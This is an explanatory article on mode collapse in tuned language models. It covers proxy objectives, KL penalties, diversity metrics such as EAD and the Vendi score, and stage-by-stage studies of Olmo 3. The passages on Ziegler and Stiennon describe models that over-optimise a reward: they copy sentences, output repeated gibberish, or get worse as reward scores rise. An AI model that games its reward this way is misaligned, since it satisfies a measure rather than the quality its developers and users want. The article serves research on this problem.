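# Mode collapse in tuned language models: why optimising for approval or fluency narrows what they write

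## What do "mode collapse" and "proxy objective" mean?

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model concentrates its output on a few answers even though many acceptable ones exist. In language models it appears mainly after tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, pleases raters or solves problems. A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in that developers optimise in place of the quality they want. The common proxies for language models are fluency (how natural a text reads) and approval (whether a rater prefers it to another text). Tuning a model toward a proxy usually makes its answers less varied.

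### Answers as samples

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It works one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study of tuning on human judgements, write this as

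$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{0 \le k < n} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

where ρ is the model and each x is a token. To answer a prompt, the software holds the prompt fixed, draws a next token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. An answer is therefore one sample from a distribution, and a second run may give a different one. Nobody can judge the spread of the distribution from a single answer.

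A setting called temperature also changes the spread when tokens are drawn. Low values favour likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the likeliest one, so every run gives the same text. A user can undo this narrowing by changing the setting, whereas training narrows the probabilities the model produces.

### What each training stage optimises

Pretraining maximises the probability that the model gives to the actual next token across a very large body of text. This produces the base model, whose output distribution is broad because many people wrote the text.

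Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) maximises the probability of example answers that developers have chosen. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They explain that imitation falls short because the training score does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and because it pushes the model to spread probability over all the examples, including the poor ones. This spreading lowers quality, but it also keeps the model's output varied.

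The next stage replaces imitation with judgement. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, then learns to predict those choices by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the rater preferred, y_l the one the rater rejected, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the first answer scores 2 points higher.

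Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to maximise the reward model's score on its own answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The gains can be large. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

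Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It maximises the modelled chance that the preferred answer beats the rejected one, and scores both answers using the language model's own probabilities. This removes the step of training a separate reward model, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

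Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model to maximise the share of its answers that pass an automatic check, such as whether the result of a calculation is right. In *Lecture 10* of a course on tuning methods, Lambert describes it as the same training loop as RLHF with a different source of reward.

### Reward minus a penalty

The usual objective for the reinforcement learning stage is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent of this formula, whose value training maximises:

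$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

The symbol π stands for the model in training, π_ref for the reference model and r for the reward, and the outer average runs over the prompts x. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

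$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The divergence penalty discourages narrowing, but it can be small. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often. If tuning moves the split to 90 and 10, the divergence is about 0.37. If the second answer disappears, it is about 0.69. With β at 0.1, a value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the penalty for losing the second answer is only 0.07 units of reward, on a scale where the scores of the starting model's answers had a standard deviation of 1.

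The choice of reference model also matters. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, it is most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning run. A penalty based on either model protects the variety that remains after supervised fine-tuning but does not restore the variety of the base model.

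Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It deters the model from "collapsing to a single mode", and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are still reliable. Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out and trained a model to continue passages from novels, with a reward from a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews to score how positive a text was. The model reached a mean score equivalent to 99.97% positive. The paper prints two continuations for each of three passages, and all six are the same string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" In a second run, the researchers added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many outputs. The output then varied but was still gibberish, because nothing tied it to a model of natural language.

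The standard objective therefore combines both stand-ins. Approval enters through the reward, and fluency largely through the KL penalty, because text to which the reference model assigns high probability tends to read naturally. Ziegler and colleagues relied on this division in their style experiments, where raters judged only the style and the KL penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

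Lambert reports that many recipes with verifiable rewards now omit the penalty, and that among 2026 models, GLM-5 and the Kimi series were trained without it. One reason he gives is that automatic checks are much less prone to exploitation than reward models. Setting β to zero removes the explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model, but Lambert adds that training on the model's own samples still tends to keep it near its starting point.

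### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The usual explanation is that, among ordinary outputs, the measure correlates with the quality it is meant to track, so it looks reliable. Optimisation then searches for outputs with unusually high scores, and some of those score highly for reasons unrelated to that quality.

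Once every candidate text reads well, a fluency score is little help in telling which is better. One such score is the probability that a language model assigns to a text. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often the more probable of two summaries was also the one a human labeller preferred. On pairs from their tuned models, this happened no more than half the time, while their reward model agreed with the labellers 62% of the time. Agreement for ROUGE, an older score that counts words shared with a reference summary, fell similarly, from about 57% on summaries from the supervised models to about 50% on those from the tuned ones.

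Approval comes closer to what developers want, but the same problem arises at two points. Raters may reward something other than the intended quality. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but gave no instruction about copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The researchers called the model a "smart copier" and suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copying did make the summaries truthful, so the approval had some basis, but it didn't match the researchers' notion of quality.

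The other gap lies between the raters and the reward model trained to imitate them. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models, each optimised more heavily against the same early reward model, then asked labellers to compare the outputs with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. The over-optimised summaries also became less varied. One from the most heavily optimised model begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The same misspelt "stubbornly postponees" appears in the summary of an unrelated post about a work computer, and "negatively effecting" recurs in several summaries.

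A verifiable reward narrows the gap between the score and what it is meant to measure, because a correct sum is correct whoever checks it. It is still a proxy when developers want more than correctness, such as a clear explanation or several methods of solution. In their standard form, r(x, y), all these rewards score one answer at a time, so they don't measure how much ten answers to the same prompt differ.

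### From image generators to language models

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) as a way to generate data such as images. A GAN has two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the training data or from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, each improving in response to the other. They also warned of a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained too long without an update to the discriminator may map too many different random inputs to the same image.

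By the time of the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a survey of GANs, the name "mode collapse" was in use alongside the older one. The tutorial describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. In a partial collapse, the generated images share a colour scheme or texture, or show the same dog from several angles. The tutorial's clearest illustration is a toy problem whose training data form several separate clusters. Each cluster is a "mode", meaning a local peak in the distribution. The generator produced points from only one cluster at a time, and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one.

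GANs were a poor fit for text because the method needs output that can change by tiny amounts, which words cannot do. The term reached language models by analogy. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues referred to modes when they justified the KL penalty. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* explicitly compares language models with earlier generative models and applies the term to the loss of variety after RLHF or instruction tuning. Its examples include models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry and models that cannot produce random numbers. It argues that the problem persists because the typical single answer improves, while the loss of variety is visible only across a large collection of answers.

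The analogy is limited because GAN training and preference tuning have different targets. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the ideal outcome of GAN training is a generator that reproduces the full data distribution, so a collapsed GAN has missed its target. Preference tuning rewards high-scoring answers, so a model that gives fewer kinds of answer may be getting better at its objective.

### Two common confusions

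The mode of a distribution is its most probable outcome. The mean is the average of all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a model's answers to some question are 20 words long half the time, 100 words long 30% of the time and 120 words long the remaining 20%. The mode is 20 words and the mean is 64, though no answer is 64 words long. Output concentrated on a mode can therefore be far from the mean. Popular accounts often confuse the two when they describe a narrowed model as one that writes the average of everything it has read. Where the output of tuned models falls has to be measured.

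Model collapse, a different problem with a similar name, is the degradation that occurs when developers train models on data generated by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. Rare material disappears early, sometimes while overall performance seems to improve. Over repeated rounds, the model may lose most of its variance and begin to confuse concepts. Mode collapse, by contrast, can occur after a single round of preference tuning in a model that learned from human writing. The two problems can overlap. *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that text from ChatGPT has spread so widely online, and into the training data of competing systems, that even models without RLHF pick up its narrowness.

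## How is the variety of a model's output measured?

Researchers measure variety by drawing several answers from a model and comparing them. The result depends on which answers they compare and on what they count as a difference.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used a typical procedure to measure variety in 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from each training stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers from each version, computed up to four measures on each set, and averaged the results over the prompts.

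### Within one prompt and across prompts

That procedure measures within-prompt diversity, which is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ. To measure across-prompt diversity, a researcher takes one answer to each of many prompts and compares the answers.

A model's output can be diverse across prompts but not within a single prompt, or the reverse. Asked for the capitals of fifty countries, a good model gives the same answer to each question every time and fifty different answers overall. A model may also write varied stories for any single prompt and still use the same stock phrases in all its stories. The misspelling that recurred across Stiennon and colleagues' summaries was also a lack of diversity across prompts, and repeated sampling from one post could not have shown that it appeared in summaries of other posts. Because across-prompt diversity also depends on how varied the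 prompts are, a fair comparison gives every model the same prompts.

### Counting words

The simplest measure, Distinct, divides the number of different tokens in the output by the total number of tokens. It can also count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Distinct is known to penalise length, because longer texts repeat more words. Suppose a program draws words at random from a list of 1,000. In 100 draws it will produce about 95 different words, a score of 0.95. In 1,000 draws it will produce about 632, a score of 0.63, although the source has not changed.

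Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the observed count by the count expected from random draws:

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{L}\right]}$$

Here U is the number of different tokens, L the total number and V the size of the vocabulary. Both outputs of the random program now score about 1. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposed this correction and showed that plain Distinct falls roughly in a straight line as texts from dialogue and social media datasets get longer, while the adjusted score stays steady. The correction assumes that every word is equally likely, which is not true of any language, so the score is useful for comparing models but means little by itself. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the score only as a measure of lexical richness.

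Word counts also fail to detect paraphrase, so sixteen rewordings of one idea score as varied. Karouzos and colleagues found that vocabulary can grow more varied while meaning narrows.

### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings receive similar numbers. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting the average similarity over all pairs of K answers from 1 gives the mean embedding distance:

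$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A value near 0 means the embedding network detects almost no difference between the answers. The result therefore depends on the choice of network and on whether one compares embeddings or something else. For computer programs, Karouzos and colleagues used a network trained on code and also compared the programs' syntax trees, which represent their grammatical structure. After DPO, correct programs from one line of models were less varied by embedding distance but more varied by structural distance. Embedding distance fell from 0.17 to 0.11 on one coding benchmark and from 0.18 to 0.12 on the other, while structural distance rose from 0.59 to 0.67 and from 0.68 to 0.78.

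Embeddings can also place two answers close together because they share a topic, even if they disagree. An inference classifier can detect the disagreement, because it estimates the probability that one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtracted the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, averaged the result over both directions and all pairs of answers, and subtracted this average from 1. A score near 0 means the answers imply each other, 1 means they are logically neutral, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments.

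On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the mean embedding distance was 0.41 for the base model and 0.09 for a fully tuned model that reasons before it answers, but the contradiction score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. The researchers could not tell whether the tuned model was still expressing several points of view or was merely inconsistent. The classifier was trained on single sentences, so the researchers matched sentences by their position in each answer. As a result, two answers that make the same points in a different order may look unrelated.

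### From entropy to the Vendi score

When answers fall into a fixed set of options, such as the letters of a multiple-choice question, Shannon entropy measures their spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where p_i is the share of answers that choose option i. Taking the exponential of H turns it into an effective number of options, meaning the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. Four equally likely options give 4. A split of 90% and 10% gives 1.38.

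Entropy estimated from a small sample is too low on average. The usual approximation for the shortfall is (S − 1)/2n, where S is the number of options and n the number of samples. With ten equally likely options and 16 samples, the shortfall is about 0.28, which reduces the effective number of options from 10 to about 7.5. In free text, almost every long answer is unique, so a calculation based on exact matches counts 16 paraphrases as 16 separate options.

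The Vendi score keeps the idea of an effective number but allows for partial similarity. Friedman and Dieng, who introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrowed the approach from ecology, where researchers use the exponential of entropy to measure the diversity of species. The calculation starts from a table K that holds the similarity of every answer to every other, with 1 on the diagonal. Dividing the table by the number of answers, n, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1. Each eigenvalue can be read as the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction of difference. The score is

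$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

It runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

Take four answers that form two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs:

$$\frac{K}{4}=\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, or about 0.693, and its exponential is 2, so the four answers count as two.

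If two answers have a similarity of 0.8, dividing their similarity matrix by 2 gives a matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and the score is about 1.38, which means the two answers count as about 1.38 distinct answers.

The score is easy to misread as a count of distinct ideas. Sixteen answers in four identical groups, with nothing shared between groups, score exactly 4, but sixteen different answers that all have a similarity of 0.68 to one another score about 4.15. The mean distance is 0.80 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so reporting it alongside the score helps distinguish them. As Karouzos and colleagues point out, however, agreement between the two measures is weak confirmation because both are calculated from the same embeddings.

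*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to a family of effective numbers called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give rare answers. For the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, the order-0 version counts both fully and gives 2, the ordinary score gives 1.38, and the order-2 version, which favours common items, gives 1.22. If a model loses only its rare answers, its order-0 score will fall more than its order-2 score. None of the measures described so far examines the structure of a long text, so stories that share a plot outline can still score as varied.

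### Temperature, length and wrong answers

A temperature of T raises the odds between any two options to the power 1/T. At 0.6, the setting Karouzos and colleagues used, a 90/10 split becomes roughly 97.5/2.5, and at 2 it becomes 75/25, so comparing models at different temperatures mixes the effect of training with the effect of the setting. Using the same setting for all of them is better but still not neutral, since models may be designed for different settings. When the researchers moved the base model from its recommended settings to the shared ones, its mean embedding distance fell by 11%, its EAD by 18% and its contradiction score by 3%. Their comparison therefore, if anything, understates how much variety tuning removes.

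Length can also affect measures of variety that don't count words, such as how often two samples match exactly. If an answer requires ten independent choices between two equally likely wordings, two samples have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, even when every version means the same thing. Karouzos and colleagues checked their embedding results for a length effect and found no consistent pattern across tasks. Answers to school mathematics problems averaged 137 words and an embedding distance of 0.13, while answers to questions about common misconceptions averaged 142 words and a distance of 0.26. This check compares tasks, so it doesn't rule out an effect of length when two models answer the same prompt.

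Wrong answers can distort the comparison most of all, because there are usually many more ways to be wrong than to be right. A model that stops making mistakes therefore loses unwanted variety. To separate this loss from others, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance once on all 16 answers and once on only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the distance over all answers fell from 0.41 in the base model to 0.09 in the final instruction-following model. Among correct answers it fell only from 0.12 to 0.09, so most of the apparent collapse came from the model writing fewer faulty programs. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey formatting instructions, the distance fell from 0.35 to 0.15 over all answers and from 0.33 to 0.16 over correct ones, so almost all of the loss was among correct answers.

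The HumanEval result is the less reliable of the two. The base model solved few of the problems, and the paper reports its accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. Filtering for correct answers also leaves samples of different sizes. On the school mathematics problems, the base model had about 8.5 correct answers out of 16 and the reasoning model had about 15. This matters for the Vendi score because its maximum is the number of answers. Comparing the same number of correct answers from each model would be fairer.

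There is no automatic way to check whether a story or a piece of advice is acceptable. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds a quality rating for each item into the variety score instead of using a strict cut-off. Someone still has to supply the ratings, and if they come from human approval or a reward model, the score inherits the faults of that proxy.

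### How much variety is right?

More variety is not always better. If a question has one correct answer, a model's responses should all reach the same conclusion. If a model imitates survey respondents, its answers should differ from each other about as often as the respondents' answers do. In such cases, evaluators can use a target distribution to determine the right amount of variety.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a study from September 2026, build their measure on this idea. They use the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, and divide the model's value by the target's:

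$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

where q is the model's distribution and p the target's. If people split evenly between two options, they collide half the time. A model that splits 90/10 collides 82% of the time, so R is 1.64. A value above 1 means that the model is too uniform, and a value below 1 means that it is over-dispersed, or too varied.

The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models, so the study does not compare tuned models with base models. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex and education, then asked a question from one of three opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) or the American National Election Studies (ANES). They read each model's probabilities for the answer options directly, which avoids sampling error, and compared them with the answers of at least 60 real respondents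 from the same group. The GSS alone supplied 18,270 pairs of question and group.

In a separate test on CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, each model wrote 32 programs per problem. Exact matches between whole programs are too rare to count, so the researchers used the average structural similarity of two programs in place of the collision probability. These are the median values of R before any further training:

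| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES | CodeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.04 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.84 |

Three of the four models were clearly too uniform on every survey, with one-third to two-thirds of the effective variety of the human answers. The fourth was close to the target. On code, both Qwen models appeared too varied.

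The evidence for over-dispersion on code is weak. Only 43% of the smaller Qwen model's programs and 14% of the larger one's parsed as valid Python, and the measure excluded the rest. The models also ran under different default settings. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, whereas a model's program only had to parse, so faulty programs could add to the models' variety.

Firmer evidence comes from artificial languages whose true probabilities the researchers knew. They trained 10,000 small models on each of two languages, with 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes. Models that started from random weights produced output that was too varied at the smallest sample sizes and not varied enough at most of the larger ones. Errors in a fitted distribution tend to make it more uneven, which raises the collision probability, the chance that two samples match. A model that starts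 with its probability spread too evenly has the opposite error, which can be the larger of the two when there is little data.

Supervised fine-tuning on human answers brought the models closer to the target. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every median was within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples could make the results worse, and at one point the smaller Qwen model went from 0.99 to 2.22 on the GSS. Compared with respondents whose answers were not used in training, the final medians were between 1.01 and 1.08. On code, the four models finished between 0.92 and 1.00.

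Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A model that closely matches the target distribution must therefore have nearly the right amount of variety. But a model can have the right amount of variety without matching the target. If 70% of a group favours a policy and the model gives 70% to opposing it, R is 1 even though the model's split is the reverse of the group's. So the researchers also measured how much probability would have to move between options for the model to match the respondents. The median was between 32% and 76% before fine-tuning, depending on the model and survey, and between 6% and 11% after training on all the available data.

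## How much variety is lost in tuning, and at which stage?

Early discussion of mode collapse in language models blamed RLHF, and much of it drew on *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous writer Janus. The post compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When Janus asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model gave nearly the same reply every time, even at a temperature of 1, and it often put more than 99% of its probability on a single next token. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97.

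Janus doubted that the tuned model was just acting like the base model at a low temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before the model stopped giving its stock reply. When Janus rewrote the opening of a reply and let the model continue, it usually accommodated the change and then returned to much the same conclusion, once word for word. Tuning did not reduce variety on every prompt. When the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 produced more evenly distributed random numbers than the base model, davinci.

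The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF". Janus added a correction later that month, after several credible sources reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had disclosed only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. It later emerged that this was a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model was trained on highly rated samples. The best-known example of collapse attributed to RLHF therefore involved a model tuned without it. The comparison with davinci had another weakness, because davinci was probably not text-davinci-002's direct ancestor. Janus thought code-davinci-002 was a more likely candidate, though code-davinci-002's random numbers looked much like davinci's.

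A reply from March 2023 compared the base model code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 and its RLHF-trained successor from OpenAI, text-davinci-003. The RLHF model did not favour 97. No model consistently had the lowest entropy across a handful of prompts, and on one prompt the base model's entropy was the lowest. Its writers saw no strong reason to think that RLHF causes more collapse than ordinary fine-tuning. If anything, they expected RLHF to cause less, because it usually includes a KL penalty and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't.

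One commenter objected that token-level entropy can miss repetition across whole texts. The example came from Janus, who had heard it from Paul Christiano, a researcher formerly at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally over-optimised a model for positive sentiment, and its stories then kept leading to a wedding party. Each story could reach the wedding by a different path, so the entropy of the next token might stay high. The anecdote also illustrates that RLHF can cause severe collapse, regardless of what narrowed text-davinci-002's output.

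Later academic studies attributed the loss to different stages. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found that variety in story writing fell most at DPO, while Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed a loss in reasoning tasks to supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues, reviewing this work, object that none of it separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data.

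### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 Olmo 3 models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One is a base model, and the other 12 are tuned models that descend from it, each by one of three routes.

The Think models reason at length before they answer. In the SFT stage, they learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They were then trained with DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers, and after that with reinforcement learning (RL) using verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

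The Instruct models answer directly. Their developers started from the Think model after its SFT stage and ran SFT again on about 2.2 million examples, which contained no reasoning traces and came from more sources, including several OpenAI models. They then applied DPO and the same kind of RL. For the six RL-Zero models, the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied RL directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

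The table shows how much the mean embedding distance between answers to the same prompt changes at each stage. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's value, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers among the 16 samples, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. The Think model's score fell from 2.1 to 1.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 6.9 to 2.6 on story prompts.

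The SFT figure in the Instruct row is relative to the base model, but Instruct training started from a Think model that had only 38% of the base model's variety left. Although the first round of SFT had reduced variety, the second raised it from 38% to 62%, with gains on 13 of the 15 tasks. DPO then lowered it to 39%.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two teacher models write in a limited range of ways, and a model trained to imitate them learns that range, whereas the Instruct examples came from a broader mix. This is plausible, but the Instruct examples also dropped the reasoning traces and added function calls, and retraining a collapsed model on any new material might widen its output. A direct test would train the same base model on equal amounts of similar data, once from two teachers and once from many.

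Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Think route, SFT removed 45% of the base model's variety on IFEval, a test of formatting instructions, and 80% on XSum, a set of news articles to summarise. In the Instruct route, DPO removed 63 points on CRUXEval, which asks for the output of a program, but only 2 on WildBench, a collection of user requests. On GSM8K, DPO added 21 points and RL then removed 37. On nine of the 15 tasks, the gap between the base model and the Instruct SFT model was larger than the drop at DPO, although the researchers describe Instruct as collapsing at DPO.

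On average, RL changed variety little in either route. Each checkpoint comes from a single training run, so shifts of 4 or 5 points could be chance. The researchers suggest that the Think model gained variety because it had almost none left when RL began, and because without a KL penalty it could again produce answers that the earlier stages had suppressed.

### What RL-Zero kept

The RL-Zero models lost little variety, but most of them also gained little skill. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. GPT-4.1-mini, which the researchers used as a judge, rated the stories of most RL-Zero models about as highly as the base model's. Their small loss of variety is therefore weak evidence that RL can make a model much better without narrowing it.

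One version did improve a great deal after longer training on code, solving 66.5% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, up from 1.6%. The average distance between its answers was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41, but this variety came mainly from incorrect programs. Among its correct programs, the distance was only 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that the version trained with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's variety, while the code version, which was trained for less time, kept 88%. They attribute the difference to the strictness of pass/fail tests on code. However, the gap shrinks from 11 points to about 4 without CRUXEval, a task on which the instruction-following model's distance doubled.

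### More words, fewer meanings

Variety in vocabulary often changed in the opposite direction to variety in meaning. The final Think model scored higher than the base model on EAD, a length-adjusted measure of word variety, in 10 of the 15 tasks. On story prompts, it used a wider range of words (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80) to tell more similar stories (embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

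Part of the rise may come from the low temperature, since base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures. Under its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1 instead of 0.6, the base model scored 0.36 on the same prompts, still less than half the Think model's score.

A reader who sees one story at a time would probably not mind the change. The GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in about 97% of comparisons, though the researchers acknowledge that automated judges are unreliable on creative work.

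### Fewer mistakes and fewer correct alternatives

Some of the lost variety consisted of errors, and the share varied by task. The table gives the embedding distance for the base and final Instruct models on all six tasks that have an automatic check. The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
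| IFEval (formatting) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues give shares of 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for the mathematics tasks, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. These are close to the shares calculated here, except for MBPP. The 38% given there matches the share of the loss that came from fewer errors, so they may have swapped the two shares.

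The narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample a model many times and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, this majority vote raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but added only 0.4 points to the Think model's 93%. The comparison is unfair because the Think model had little room to improve.

A comparison on algebra problems avoids the difficulty, because the RL-Zero mathematics model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model. Voting also depends on the most common answer being right. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, voting made almost every model less accurate.

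### The effect of written reasoning

The researchers tested whether the Think models give similar answers because writing out their reasoning leads them to the same conclusion each time. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so that the models answered without reasoning first. They report that this recovered no diversity and conclude that the collapse is in the models' weights.

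Their figures for individual tasks are less uniform. The distance changed little on most tasks and fell from 0.117 to 0.060 on HumanEval, but it rose considerably on all three summarisation tasks. It went from 0.161 to 0.323 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 for CNN/DailyMail, one of the two news collections.

The summaries also became worse. The share that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on CNN/DailyMail. Poor summaries can differ in more ways than good ones, and the researchers had no automatic way to filter them out, so the increase in variety may have little value. Still, it means their general claim fails for summarisation.

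Story prompts are a clearer exception. Without reasoning, the distance rose from 0.199 to 0.245, while the share of stories that the judge preferred to the base model's fell only from 97% to 93%. The increase in distance recovered about 13% of the variety lost since the base model. The researchers suggest that reasoning may impose a story template. Turning off reasoning is unnatural for models that learned to reason before answering. The comparison also measures only the variety of final answers, so two runs that reach the same result by different arguments count as the same.

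### Tasks that require randomness

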